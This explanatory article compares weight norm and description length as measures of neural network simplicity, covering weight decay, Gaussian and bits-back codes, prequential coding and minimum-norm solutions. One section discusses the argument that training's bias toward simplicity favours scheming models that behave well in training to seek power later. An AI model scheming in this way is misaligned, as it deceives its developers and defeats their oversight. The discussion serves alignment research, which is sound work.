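# Weight norm as a measure of simplicity in neural networks, compared with description length

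## Two measures of how simple a neural network is

Weight norm and description length are two ways of measuring how simple a neural network is. Weight norm is the overall size of the numbers inside the network, so by this measure a network is simple if its numbers are small. Description length is the number of bits needed to write down a network, or the function it computes, in some stated code, so a network is simple if it takes few bits to specify. Researchers use both measures to explain why a network trained on a limited set of examples often does well on new ones. The measures agree in some settings but rank networks in opposite orders in others, and then it matters which kind of simplicity training tends to produce. Part of the interest comes from AI safety, where a well-known argument about deceptive AI systems assumes that training tends to produce simple networks.

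### Many networks fit the same data

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. The language model GPT-3 has 175 billion of them. The network's input is a list of numbers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the products, applies a fixed nonlinear operation and passes the results to the next layer.

Training begins with random weights and adjusts them to lower the loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the correct ones on the training examples. The standard method, gradient descent, repeatedly computes the slope of the loss with respect to every weight and moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. A setting called the learning rate controls how far the weights move. Stochastic gradient descent, or SGD, estimates the slope from a small random batch of examples, which takes much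 less computation.

Interpolation means fitting every training example exactly. Usually many settings of the weights do this, and they can give different outputs on new inputs. For example, suppose a model with two weights outputs $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, and its only training example has input (2, 1) and correct output 2. Every pair of weights with $2w_1 + w_2 = 2$ fits this example. The pairs (1, 0), (0, 2) and (10, −18) all fit, but on the new input (1, 1) they give 1, 2 and −8.

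Larger networks have the same freedom in far more dimensions. In *A Simple Weight Decay Can Improve Generalization*, Krogh and Hertz (1991) note that $p$ training examples impose $p$ equations on $W$ weights, so if $p < W$ the exact solutions form a surface of at least $W - p$ dimensions. They picture this surface as a valley or rain gutter in the loss landscape. The loss is zero all along the bottom, and the training set gives no reason to prefer one point there over another.

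When several rules fit the training data equally well, which one a network learns depends on what researchers call the inductive bias of training. *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (Hubinger, 2022) gives a simple example. A network learns to separate blue shapes of one form from red shapes of another, and is then tested on the same shapes with the colors swapped. Sorting by color and sorting by shape worked equally well in training, so only the inductive bias can explain why networks, according to Hubinger, consistently sort by color.

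Large neural networks can have zero training error and still do well on new data, though statistics textbooks long warned that such models overfit. *Beyond Empirical Risk Minimization*, the abstract of a talk at the Center for Brains, Minds and Machines at MIT, describes the newer view that training minimizes some norm, explicitly or implicitly, to choose among the functions that fit the data exactly.

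### Weight norm and weight decay

A norm measures the size of a list of numbers. Two of them matter most for neural networks:

$$\|w\|_1 = \sum_i |w_i| \qquad\qquad \|w\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

The L1 norm is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. The L2 norm, which is what "weight norm" usually means, is the square root of the sum of their squares. Because it squares each weight, the L2 norm is larger for one large weight than for several small ones whose absolute values add up to the same total. The L1 norm is the same in both cases, and minimizing it tends to leave many weights at exactly zero.

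| Weights | Output for (2, 1) | Output for (1, 1) | L1 norm | L2 norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.4) | 2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.89 |
| (1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 2) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| (10, −18) | 2 | −8 | 28 | 20.6 |

Of all the exact solutions, (0.8, 0.4) has the smallest L2 norm and (1, 0) has the smallest L1 norm. Minimizing either norm rules out the extreme solution in the last row, but the two chosen solutions give different outputs for the new input.

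Weight decay is the usual way of keeping the L2 norm small. In its penalty form, it adds a term to the loss:

$$E(w) = E_0(w) + \tfrac{1}{2}\lambda \sum_i w_i^2$$

Here $E_0$ is the ordinary loss and $\lambda$, the decay coefficient, sets how heavily size counts against a network. The slope of the extra term with respect to a weight $w_i$ is $\lambda w_i$. Gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ therefore updates each weight as follows:

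$$w_i \leftarrow (1 - \eta\lambda)\,w_i - \eta\,\frac{\partial E_0}{\partial w_i}$$

Each training step shrinks the weight by the small fraction $\eta\lambda$ and then applies the usual gradient update for the loss. *Dive into Deep Learning* explains that the method is called weight decay because the penalty alone would make the weight decay toward zero. A weight stays large only if the loss gradient keeps counteracting this shrinkage.

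Krogh and Hertz set out to explain why weight decay improves generalization, an observation they cite from a 1987 paper by Geoffrey Hinton. They proved that in a linear network even an infinitesimal decay, given enough time, leads to the smallest-norm weights among those that minimize the training error. The training examples constrain the weights only along some directions in weight space, and nothing opposes the decay along the others. A decay of the right size also reduces the effect of random errors in the training targets.

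Krogh and Hertz could prove less for networks with nonlinear units, where the valley is probably curved, there may be several disconnected valleys, and a small decay finds the smallest norm only within the valley that training has reached. They concede that nobody can show the smallest norm to be the best choice in general. They defend it on philosophical grounds, as the least complex solution "in a loose sense" and "the one that Ockham would probably have chosen". They also tested weight decay on NetTalk, the task of turning English spelling into phonemes, with a network of about 8,400 weights. After training on between 400 and 5,000 words, the network with weight decay had a clearly lower squared error on 1,000 unseen words than the one without. It also had a lower rate of wrong phonemes, though the improvement was smaller.

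That proof depends heavily on the condition "given enough time." If the gradient of the loss with respect to a weight is zero, each step multiplies the weight by $1 - \eta\lambda$. After about $1/(\eta\lambda)$ steps, called the decay timescale, the weight has fallen by a factor of $e$, to 37% of its starting value. A coefficient $\lambda$ of 0.1 is typical for language models, according to *Straight to Zero* (2025), a study of learning rate schedules. With a learning rate $\eta$ of 0.0003, the timescale would be about 33,000 steps, and a run of 3,000 steps would shrink the weight by less than a tenth.

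The decay timescale $\tau$ also describes how long past updates keep affecting the weights. *How to set AdamW's weight decay as you scale model and dataset size* (Wang and Aitchison, 2024) shows that the weights produced by AdamW are a moving average of past updates. AdamW is an optimizer widely used for language models that rescales each weight's step using running averages of its gradients. At a fixed learning rate, an update made $t$ steps ago counts in proportion to $e^{-t/\tau}$, so the shorter the timescale, the less the early part of training affects the final weights. In real runs the learning rate changes during training, and as *Straight to Zero* stresses, the value of $\eta\lambda$ at one moment is not enough to determine how much each past update contributes.

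Explicit weight decay is one source of small weights. Some optimizers also favor them as a side effect, without a penalty in the loss. "Norm pressure" refers to both kinds of influence.

### Description length and Kolmogorov complexity

In another mathematical reading of Ockham's razor, the simplest object is the one with the shortest description. The length of a description depends on the code, which is an agreement about which strings of bits stand for which objects. If a code uses 16 bits for each weight, a network with a million weights takes 16 million bits whatever the weights are. A code that lists only the nonzero weights and their positions would give a much shorter description of a network that is mostly zeros, and a longer one of a network with no zeros.

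Statisticians turned this into a rule for choosing models, the minimum description length principle. *Algorithmic Simplification of Neural Networks with Mosaic-of-Motifs* (2026) summarizes the rule as choosing the model that gives the shortest description of the data, relative to a class of models and a compressor. In the simplest version, the description has two parts, the bits for the model and the bits for correcting its errors. A bigger model is therefore better only if it saves more bits on corrections than it adds to the model's description. Hinton and van Camp (1993) observed in *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights* that weight decay is a special case if the code assumes that weights follow a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution of fixed width.

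Kolmogorov complexity uses the most flexible code there is, a general programming language. For a string $x$ and a universal computer $U$, one that can run any program, the definition is

$$K(x) = \min\{\,|p| : U(p) = x\,\}$$

where $|p|$ is the length of the program $p$ in bits. In words, $K(x)$ is the length of the shortest program that prints $x$ and then stops. A different programming language changes the answer by at most a constant, the length of a program that translates between the two languages. Theorists usually ignore the constant, since it does not grow with $x$. That is less comfortable when the question is which of two particular networks is simpler, because the constant may exceed the difference between them.

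No algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, because a shorter program that is still running might eventually stop and print the right string. Researchers instead use upper bounds, such as the size of a compressed file. The definition also ignores running time. Vendrov (2022), in *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, suggests that the shortest sorting program is probably bogosort, which is extremely slow because it shuffles a list at random until the list happens to be in order. A neural network, by contrast, has a fixed amount of computation for each output.

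"Description length" is also ambiguous for neural networks, because it can refer to a description of the weights or of the function they compute. Many settings of the weights compute the same function. For example, swapping two hidden units along with their connections changes the list of weights but not the outputs. Describing the weights and the network's layout is one way to describe the function, so the function can never be much more complex than the weights, but it can be far simpler. For instance, a network that adds numbers may have weights that look like noise, while a program for addition takes one line.

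### A million ones and a million coin tosses

Suppose one network has a million weights, all exactly 1. Its L2 norm is the square root of a million, which is 1,000. A program that prints "1" a million times fits on one short line, so describing the weights takes perhaps a few hundred bits.

In a second network, each of the million weights is set to either 0.001 or −0.001 by a coin toss. The squares of the weights add up to 1, so the L2 norm is 1, a thousandth of the first network's. But describing the weights takes about a million bits, one for each toss. A much shorter description is unlikely to exist, because fewer than one in a million of the possible sequences of tosses can be produced by a program more than 20 bits shorter than the sequence itself. The second network is therefore much simpler than the first by weight norm, but thousands of times more complex by description length.

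Unlike the weight norm, which depends on the scale of the weights, description length depends on their pattern. Multiplying every weight in a network by ten makes the norm ten times larger but adds only a few characters to the program that prints the weights.

The difference in simplicity is a little less clear for the functions than for the lists. If the weights form a single linear layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the list of ones makes every output the sum of the inputs. The coin-toss weights shrink a typical input to about 3% of its length. Specifying this second function exactly still takes about a million bits, but a rough description could be just "output nearly zero". Which function counts as simple can therefore depend on how precise the description must be.

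### Why the choice of measure matters

Scheming means behaving well in training in order to gain power later for a goal the developers did not intend. A schemer and a well-intentioned model can behave identically in training, so which one results depends on the inductive bias, and according to the simplicity argument this bias favors the schemer. Hubinger divides a model into a picture of the world, a procedure for making plans and a goal. Any capable model needs much the same picture and procedure, so the difference in complexity comes from the goal. A model that directly shares the developers' objective must encode all of it, however intricate. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal, because almost any such goal gives it a reason to behave well in training, so training can settle on the simplest. Hubinger measures simplicity by the length of the code needed to write out the model's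 algorithm, which is a form of description length. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, calls this "re-writing simplicity" and often prefers to count the parameters that a network uses for an algorithm. Carlsmith accepts that schemers can probably have simpler goals, but expects the advantage to be small.

Some alignment writers reply that the argument uses the wrong measure, because gradient descent with weight decay finds networks with a low norm rather than a short description. Vendrov made this point in a dispute over a related claim, that training favors networks which search through possible plans because search is a compact program. Gradient descent, Vendrov wrote, holds time and memory fixed "while selecting for low L2 norm". A commenter on Vendrov's post objected that behaviors with short descriptions occupy more of the space of possible weights, so a search from a random starting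 point tends to find them anyway. An answer in the thread gave the counterexample of a model that is just one square matrix of weights, whose behavior generally has no description shorter than the matrix itself. If the alignment writers are right, a short program for a schemer's goal is no evidence that training will find it, and the original argument needs a separate reason to think that a network with such a goal can have a low weight norm. The argument would not need that separate reason if networks with low norms also had short descriptions, and *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (Musat, 2026) proves a close relation between the two measures for one special class of networks.

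## Squared weight norm as a code length

The derivation of weight decay from a fixed-width Gaussian code is short, but if any of its assumptions fails, weight norm and description length can diverge.

### Deriving the code

A sender has a set of inputs with their correct outputs, and a receiver has only the inputs. The sender wants to communicate the outputs in as few bits as possible. In Hinton and van Camp's two-part description, the sender trains a network whose layout both sides already know, then sends its weights and the corrections to its outputs.

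To send the weights, the two sides need a list of possible values and a probability for each. They agree to round every weight to a multiple of a small step $\delta$. They also agree to treat the weights as independent draws from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$, which sets the width of the bell curve. If $\delta$ is much smaller than $\sigma$, the probability of a rounded value $w$ is roughly the height of the curve at $w$ times the width of the step:

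$$P(w) \approx \frac{\delta}{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}}\; e^{-w^2/2\sigma^2}$$

The best code for a known set of probabilities spends about $-\log_2 P$ bits on a value of probability $P$, so likely values get short codewords. Taking the logarithm gives the cost of one weight in bits:

$$L(w) = \frac{w^2}{2\sigma^2 \ln 2} + \log_2\frac{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}}{\delta}$$

With $\sigma = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.001$, the second term comes to 8.0 bits. A weight of 0 therefore costs 8.0 bits, a weight of 0.1 costs 8.7 and a weight of 0.5 costs 26. For a network with $W$ weights, the costs add up to

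$$L = \frac{\|w\|_2^2}{2\sigma^2 \ln 2} + W\log_2\frac{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}}{\delta}$$

All networks of one architecture share the second term, so the one with the smallest squared norm has the shortest code.

Hinton and van Camp encode the corrections in the same way, with a Gaussian for the network's errors, so the code length of the corrections grows with the squared error. Minimizing the length of the whole message means minimizing the squared error plus a constant times the sum of the squared weights, which is weight decay written as a penalty. They took the practical success of weight decay as "a vindication of this crude MDL [minimum description length] approach".

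### The Bayesian reading

The same formula has a second interpretation, which David MacKay developed into a practical framework for neural networks in 1992. The Gaussian becomes a prior, a statement of how plausible each weight is before any data arrive. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a set of weights given the data is proportional to the prior probability of those weights times the probability that the network assigns to the correct outputs. Let $E_0$ be the average loss over $N$ training examples, measured as the negative natural logarithm of the probability the network gives to the right answer. The most probable weights are then those that minimize

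$$N E_0(w) + \frac{\|w\|_2^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

Dividing by $N$ gives the penalty form of weight decay, with

$$\lambda = \frac{1}{N\sigma^2}$$

For 50,000 examples and $\sigma = 0.1$, the decay coefficient is 0.002. Doubling the number of examples halves it, because the data count for more while the prior stays the same. *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks* (Shen, Daheim and colleagues, 2024) uses this correspondence to replace the prior in its Bayesian training method with an ordinary decay coefficient.

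In practice, few people start from a belief about $\sigma$. Hinton and van Camp recommend trying several decay strengths, each of which corresponds to a different code, and keeping the one that works best on held-out data. The code-length interpretation also requires the penalty to be part of the loss, so it doesn't apply to AdamW's decoupled weight decay, which shrinks the weights in a separate step.

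### What the Gaussian code cannot exploit

A zero weight has no effect on the network's output, but it still takes 8 bits to encode in the example above. Adding a million zero weights to a network lengthens its code by 8 million bits and leaves its norm unchanged, so the squared norm ranks code lengths only within one architecture. The 8 bits are also somewhat arbitrary, since rounding ten times more finely adds 3.3 bits to every weight.

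Repetition and other patterns across the weights don't shorten the Gaussian code either, because it treats each weight as an independent draw. The code needs about 80 million bits for the million ones from the previous section but only 8 million for the million coin tosses of ±0.001, although the ones have by far the shorter program.

*Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (Miller, O'Neill and Bui, 2023) derives weight decay from Kolmogorov complexity by treating a network's weights as independent draws from a Gaussian. For independent draws, the average Kolmogorov complexity per symbol approaches the entropy of the distribution. The derivation is sound for weights that really are random draws, but in the interesting cases training has put structure into the weights, and a program that produces them can be far shorter than the entropy estimate.

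The width $\sigma$ matters as well. A sender can choose it after training to suit the weights, and transmit it first at negligible cost. The best value is the root mean square of the weights, $\|w\|_2/\sqrt{W}$, and substituting it into the total gives

$$L = W\log_2\|w\|_2 + \text{constant}$$

where the constant depends only on $W$ and $\delta$. The logarithm of the norm has taken the place of its square. Networks of one architecture keep their ranking, but the exchange rate between small weights and a good fit to the data changes. Under the fixed code, halving every weight saves many bits if the weights are large and almost none if they are already small. Under the fitted code it saves exactly one bit per weight at any size, as long as $\sigma$ stays well above the rounding step. Weight decay would have to grow stronger as the weights shrank in order to imitate this.

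If each layer gets its own fitted $\sigma$, the ranking can change too. Hinton and van Camp consider separate values sensible because inputs and outputs may have quite different scales. For two layers with the same number of weights, norms of 3 and 3 give a smaller total squared norm than norms of 1 and 5 (18 against 26). But the fitted code is shorter for 1 and 5, because its length depends on the product of the two norms (9 against 5).

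### Noisy weights and the bits-back argument

Hinton and van Camp's main complaint about the simple Gaussian code was that it sends every weight with the same precision, which they called "a terrible waste of bits". Some weights need only a rough value because they can change a good deal before the network's predictions suffer. Hinton and van Camp therefore replaced each weight with a bell curve $Q$, with mean $\mu$ and noise width $\sigma_Q$. Training adjusts both numbers for every weight. A weight with a wide $Q$ takes fewer bits to send, but it makes the network's outputs noisier and the corrections longer.

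At first sight noise should make a weight more expensive, since the sender now has two numbers to communicate. The bits-back argument, which Honkela and Valpola (2004), in *Variational Learning and Bits-Back Coding*, trace to work by Wallace in 1990, explains why it does not:

1. The sender uses a stream of random bits to pick one precise value $w$ from $Q$, and sends that value with the agreed Gaussian prior $P$. With a very fine rounding step $t$, this costs $-\log_2 t - \log_2 P(w)$ bits.
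2. The sender transmits the corrections, so the receiver now has all the correct outputs.
3. The receiver runs the same learning algorithm on the same data and arrives at the same $Q$. Knowing both $Q$ and $w$, the receiver can work out which random bits the sender used. There are $-\log_2 t - \log_2 Q(w)$ of them.
4. Those bits could have been another file that the sender wanted to transmit anyway, so they count as a refund.

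The rounding step cancels in the subtraction. What remains, averaged over $Q$, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two distributions, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. For a prior with mean zero and width $\sigma$ it is

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) = \ln\frac{\sigma}{\sigma_Q} + \frac{\sigma_Q^2 - \sigma^2 + \mu^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

in natural units, and dividing by $\ln 2$ converts it to bits. The squared weight is still there, as $\mu^2$, but precision now enters through $\sigma_Q$. With $\sigma = 0.1$, the costs in bits are:

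| Mean of the weight | Rounded to 0.001 | Noise width 0.001 | Noise width 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.0 | 5.9 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 8.7 | 6.6 | 0.7 |
| 0.5 | 26.0 | 24.0 | 18.0 |

A weight of 0.1 that tolerates a lot of noise takes 0.7 bits to encode, while a weight of 0 that has to be accurate takes 5.9 bits, even though the weight of 0 is simpler by norm. If the noise width is fixed in advance and the same for all weights, only $\mu^2$ varies and the formula reduces to ordinary weight decay.

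Later work also ties code length to precision. *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, a paper on minimum description length and the geometry of neural networks, gives shorter codes to solutions that occupy more volume in weight space, because their weights can be specified less precisely. In *Risk Bounds on MDL Estimators for Linear Regression Models*, Takeishi and Takeuchi (2024) derive a precision-based code for a network with one hidden layer, training only the output weights. They choose the rounding step for each direction in weight space according to how strongly the data depend on it, and use no bits for directions that hardly matter. With $d$ inputs, about $d(d+3)/2$ directions carry roughly 97% of the total sensitivity, however many hidden units there are. For ten inputs that is 65 directions, even in a network with thousands of output weights.

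### Codes that reward other regularities

Changing the agreed distribution changes which networks count as simple. A Laplace distribution has a sharper peak at zero and heavier tails than a Gaussian. Under it, the code length of a weight grows linearly with $|w|$, so the total code length grows linearly with the L1 norm. If the scale parameter is 0.1 and the rounding step is again 0.001, a weight of 0.5 takes about 15 bits, compared with 26 under the Gaussian. Williams (1994), in *Bayesian Regularisation and Pruning using a Laplace Prior*, argues from symmetry and maximum entropy that this is the more natural prior for network weights. During training, the L1 penalty pulls every nonzero weight toward zero with the same force, so weights stay nonzero if the data support them strongly enough to balance that force, and the rest go to zero.

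Even the Laplace code uses 7.6 bits for each zero. A sparse code avoids this by first recording which weights are zero. If nine tenths of a million weights are zero, recording their positions takes about 0.47 million bits. The remaining 100,000 weights take 8.7 bits each, which brings the total to 1.3 million bits, compared with 8 million for the plain Gaussian code. Musat's theorem also uses a code that includes the nonzero weights and their positions.

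A third kind of code is shorter when weights share a value. Nowlan and Hinton (1992), in *Simplifying Neural Networks by Soft Weight-Sharing*, model the weights with a mixture of several Gaussians whose centers, widths and proportions adapt during training. Weights that cluster tightly around a few values have short codes, wherever those values lie, so a million weights equal to 1 would no longer need a long code. In simulations on two problems, this penalty worked better than earlier ones. But it ignores the order of the weights, so weights that alternate regularly between 0 and 1 have the same code length as weights set to 0 or 1 by coin tosses.

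Hinton and van Camp combined a mixture of five Gaussians with their noisy weights and tested it on predicting the effectiveness of peptide molecules. The network had 521 weights and 105 training examples. They tested it on 420 other molecules and measured its error relative to the error from always guessing the average. Without a penalty, the relative error was 0.967, barely better than guessing the average. Carefully tuned weight decay reduced it to 0.317, and the new method reached 0.286 in the run with the lowest training objective. The weights in that run formed three fairly sharp clusters.

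The improvement over weight decay is small, and Hinton and van Camp called the results preliminary. The network with the shortest description was useless. All its weights except the output bias had the same negative value, and its relative error was about 1. Training reached this solution whenever the objective included the full description length of the weights from the start, so they phased that term in gradually. They called this result "a serious embarrassment" for the principle or for their way of describing the weights. It shows that a shorter code does not guarantee a better network, at least with so few examples.

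A mixture code can in theory come close to the length of the shortest program. Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, prove this for transformers, the architecture behind most language models, if the layers share their weights and groups of weights share an adaptive mixture. As the network's size limits grow, its best achievable code length matches that of the best program-based description up to a constant. However, training can fail to find a network with a short code. For the task of deciding whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones, they built a network by hand with a code length of about 870 bits. It was always right, including on test inputs outside the training range. Gradient descent from random weights, using the same objective with its penalty on code length, produced a network of about 2.8 million bits, more than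 3,000 times as long. That network fit the training set perfectly but was right on only 60% of those test inputs.

### How well weight codes compress real networks

Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, measured how many bits different codes need to transmit the labels of two image collections, including the bits needed to describe the model. MNIST has 60,000 handwritten digits for training, and CIFAR-10 has 50,000 small photographs in ten classes. The variational code follows Hinton and van Camp's scheme, which uses noisy weights, with a single Gaussian prior. The table gives code lengths in thousands of bits.

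| Code | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| No model, all ten classes equally likely | 199 | 166 |
| Every weight at 32 bits | over 8,600 | over 428,000 |
| Compressed weights | over 400 | over 14,000 |
| Variational | 22.2 | 89.0 |
| Prequential | 4.1 | 45.3 |

Sending the weights directly gives a far longer code than using no model, even when the weights are heavily compressed. The variational code compresses the labels, but the networks that gave the shortest variational codes were small and reached only 62% to 67% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test set. On the same dataset, the prequential code was half as long as the variational code, and its network reached 93%.

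Prequential coding transmits the labels without sending the network's weights. Sender and receiver agree on an architecture, a training procedure and a random seed. The sender transmits the first few labels without a model, and both sides train the same network on them. The sender then uses that network's predictions to encode the next batch, which takes few bits if the predictions are good, and both sides retrain on all the labels sent so far. This repeats until the receiver has all the labels and can reproduce the final network exactly. The code length depends on how quickly the network learns to predict labels it has not yet seen, and the calculation does not use the squared weight norm.

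The variational code compressed poorly, even though it was designed to minimize code length. Blier and Ollivier suggest that the optimizer may have failed to find the best noisy weights, that independent noise on each weight may describe good solutions poorly, or that even an exact Bayesian code might be longer than the prequential one. They doubt that the Gaussian prior was the main cause, because changing its width or using a more flexible prior made little difference. The code did resist memorization. When they gave the MNIST images random labels, variational training left no information in the weights, although ordinary training can fit such labels.

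Better optimization has since removed part of the problem. With an improved variational optimizer, Shen and colleagues trained a 773-million-weight version of GPT-2 to a perplexity of 12.6, against 13.0 with AdamW (perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text). On the ImageNet photograph collection, a standard image network reached 77.5% accuracy with their optimizer, against 75.2% with AdamW. They did not measure code length in those experiments, so the results do not show whether variational codes can become as short as prequential ones. Bornschein, Li and Hutter (2022), in *Sequential Learning Of Neural Networks for Prequential MDL*, have also shortened prequential codes by large margins on a range of image datasets by training continuously and replaying earlier examples.

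A prequential code describes the labels and the network together. Blier and Ollivier proposed isolating the network's share by subtracting the number of bits needed to encode the labels if the receiver already had the final network. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) uses this difference as a rough estimate of a model's description length. In *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) proved that, for networks that fit their training data almost exactly, the difference is on average an upper bound on the description length of the trained weights. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, its correlation with the gap between training and test performance was above 0.9.

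The code in that proof comes from the training procedure. Weights have a short description if the procedure would often produce them, given the same inputs and the range of labels those inputs could have had. A small difference is therefore not independent evidence that training prefers simple networks, because "simple" here partly means "often produced by training".

*Requential Coding* (2026) also describes a network through its training, but has the models generate the training data. The resulting code is far shorter than earlier ones, by a margin that grows with model size, and its length doesn't depend on the number of weights or the randomness of the original data. For now the method serves to measure description length, since the time needed to produce the actual message grows exponentially with the divergence between the distributions involved. It also overestimates description length,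 because the code grows with every training step even if the network later forgets what it learned.

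## What the smallest norm selects in linear and shallow networks

For linear models and networks with one hidden layer, mathematicians can work out which of the functions that fit the training data has the smallest weight norm. That function has a short description only in some cases.

### More weights than examples

Stack the $n$ training inputs as the rows of a matrix $X$ with $p$ columns, one for each weight, and put the correct outputs in a vector $y$. If $p > n$ and no training input is a combination of the others, infinitely many weight vectors satisfy $Xw = y$. The one with the smallest L2 norm is

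$$\hat w = X^\top (XX^\top)^{-1} y$$

The matrix that multiplies $y$ is the pseudoinverse of $X$. In the earlier example with one training input (2, 1) and output 2, $XX^\top$ is 5, so the formula gives (2, 1) × 2/5 = (0.8, 0.4).

Gradient descent reaches this solution without any weight decay, provided that it starts at zero:

1. The gradient of the squared error is proportional to $X^\top(Xw - y)$, which is a weighted sum of the training inputs.
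2. Since the weights start at zero and every step adds such a sum, they always remain a weighted sum of the training inputs.
3. Only one interpolating solution has this form. Every other one equals it plus a vector perpendicular to all the training inputs, and by Pythagoras' theorem that makes it longer.

From any other starting point, gradient descent leaves the perpendicular part of the initial weights unchanged. Starting at (1, −2), which is perpendicular to (2, 1), it ends at (1.8, −1.6). This solution also fits the training example, but on the new input (1, 1) it gives 0.2 instead of the smallest-norm solution's 1.2. Weight decay would remove the perpendicular part over several decay timescales.

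### Two identical inputs

Suppose a model has two inputs that always carry the same value, and the correct output is that value. Any two weights that add up to 1 fit the data.

| Weights | L1 norm | Squared L2 norm | Nonzero weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (0.8, 0.2) | 1 | 0.68 | 2 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |

The L2 norm is smallest for the even split. The L1 norm is the same for all three, and a code that lists only the nonzero weights is shortest for (1, 0). All three give the same output as long as the inputs agree. If the second input fails and reads zero, (1, 0) still gives the right answer, while the even split gives half of it. If the first input fails instead, (1, 0) outputs zero.

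With $k$ identical inputs, the smallest-norm solution puts a weight of $1/k$ on each, and its squared norm is also $1/k$. Fitting a signal repeated across a hundred inputs therefore takes a hundredth of the squared norm required when the signal appears in one input, although the list of nonzero weights is a hundred times as long.

Changing the units of an input can also change which solution has the smallest norm. If one of two copies of an input is ten times as large as the other, the smallest-norm weights are about 0.099 on the large copy and 0.0099 on the small one, and 99% of the output comes from the large copy.

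### When fitting noise does little harm

Real labels contain errors, and a model that interpolates reproduces them. Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, worked out when the minimum-norm solution still predicts almost as well as the best possible weights. They assume the labels are a linear function of the inputs plus random noise.

Fitting noise is harmless if the inputs vary slightly in very many directions that hardly matter for prediction. Each training example then has its own pattern of small values along those directions. The minimum-norm solution fits the error in a label by adding a small multiple of that example's pattern to the weights. A new input has a different pattern, so these additions barely affect its prediction.

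To make this precise, let $v_1 \ge v_2 \ge \dots$ be the variances of the inputs along their independent directions, and split off the $k$ largest. The effective number of remaining directions is

$$R_k = \frac{\left(\sum_{i>k} v_i\right)^2}{\sum_{i>k} v_i^2}$$

If the remaining variances are all equal, $R_k$ is simply their number. The cutoff $k$ is the first point at which the remaining variances add up to at least a constant times $n$ times the largest of them. Up to constant factors, the extra prediction error due to noise is then the noise variance multiplied by

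$$\frac{k}{n} + \frac{n}{R_k}$$

With 1,000 examples, ten directions with variance 1 and 100,000 directions with variance 0.0001, the two fractions are each 0.01, so almost all the noise disappears from the predictions. With only 2,000 of the low-variance directions, the second fraction would be 0.5. The sum of all the variances must also be small compared with $n$ times the largest variance, or the model loses too much of the true signal.

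These conditions are strict. For data with infinitely many directions and fixed variances, Bartlett and colleagues show that if the variances decay as a power law, the $k$-th largest must shrink almost exactly as $1/k$, with a logarithmic factor just large enough to keep their sum finite. A much wider range of variances works if the number of directions is finite but grows faster than the number of examples. Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019) also found, in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, that extra weights can improve minimum-norm regression. Its error can show "double descent", rising as the number of weights approaches the number of examples and falling again beyond it. But *The Implicit Bias of Benign Overfitting* (2022) shows that if the true relationship is not linear, the minimum-norm solution generally fails to approach the best linear predictor,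 however much data there is.

Benign overfitting also shows that a small norm does not guarantee a short description. The weights and the training inputs together determine every training label, including its random error, so an exact description of the weights needs at least about as many bits as the errors do. A model with a much shorter description could not fit the training labels exactly, though its predictions on new inputs might be nearly the same.

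### From weights to neurons

A network with one hidden layer computes

$$f(x) = \sum_i a_i \max(0,\; w_i \cdot x + b_i) + c$$

Each term of the sum is a hidden neuron with input weights $w_i$, an output weight $a_i$ and a constant $b_i$ called its bias. The function $\max(0, z)$, called the rectified linear unit (ReLU), leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

Doubling a neuron's input weights and bias while halving its output weight changes nothing about the function, but it does change the norm. For a neuron with one input,

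$$a^2 + w^2 = (|a| - |w|)^2 + 2|aw|$$

The product $aw$ sets the neuron's effect on the output. For a fixed product, the sum of squares $a^2 + w^2$ is smallest when $|a| = |w|$, where it equals $2|aw|$. For example, $a = 8$ and $w = 0.5$ give 64.25, whereas $a = w = 2$ gives 8 for the same function.

Savarese, Evron and colleagues (2019), in *How do infinite width bounded norm networks look in function space?*, prove the general version, building on earlier work by Neyshabur and colleagues. If every neuron is balanced in this way, half the sum of the squared weights is

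$$\sum_i |a_i|\,\|w_i\|_2$$

An L2 penalty on the weights therefore acts as an L1 penalty on the strengths of the neurons, which penalizes the sum of those strengths. When the network has a single input, this sum is the path norm, which can also be defined for deeper networks. In a two-layer linear network with several outputs, the L2 penalty favors maps of low rank.

Under the balancing identity, minimizing the norm no longer requires an even split between duplicate neurons, because splitting a neuron into two identical neurons of half the strength leaves the sum unchanged. Within a neuron, identical inputs still share their weight equally, because $\|w_i\|_2$ is an L2 norm.

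### The cost of a function with one input

Representation cost is the smallest weight norm with which a given architecture can compute a given function. Savarese and colleagues measure it as half the squared norm, leave out the biases, and allow any number of hidden neurons. For functions of one input, they found the exact formula:

$$R(f) = \max\left(\int |f''(x)|\,dx,\;\; |f'(-\infty) + f'(\infty)|\right)$$

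The integral is the total change of slope, counting increases and decreases alike. Each ReLU neuron puts one kink in the graph, and a balanced neuron of strength $s$ changes the slope there by $s$. A given total change of slope therefore requires at least that much total neuron strength. The second part of the formula covers overall tilt. The line $f(x) = x$ has no kinks, but building it from ReLU neurons takes one that faces right and one that faces left, with a total strength of 2.

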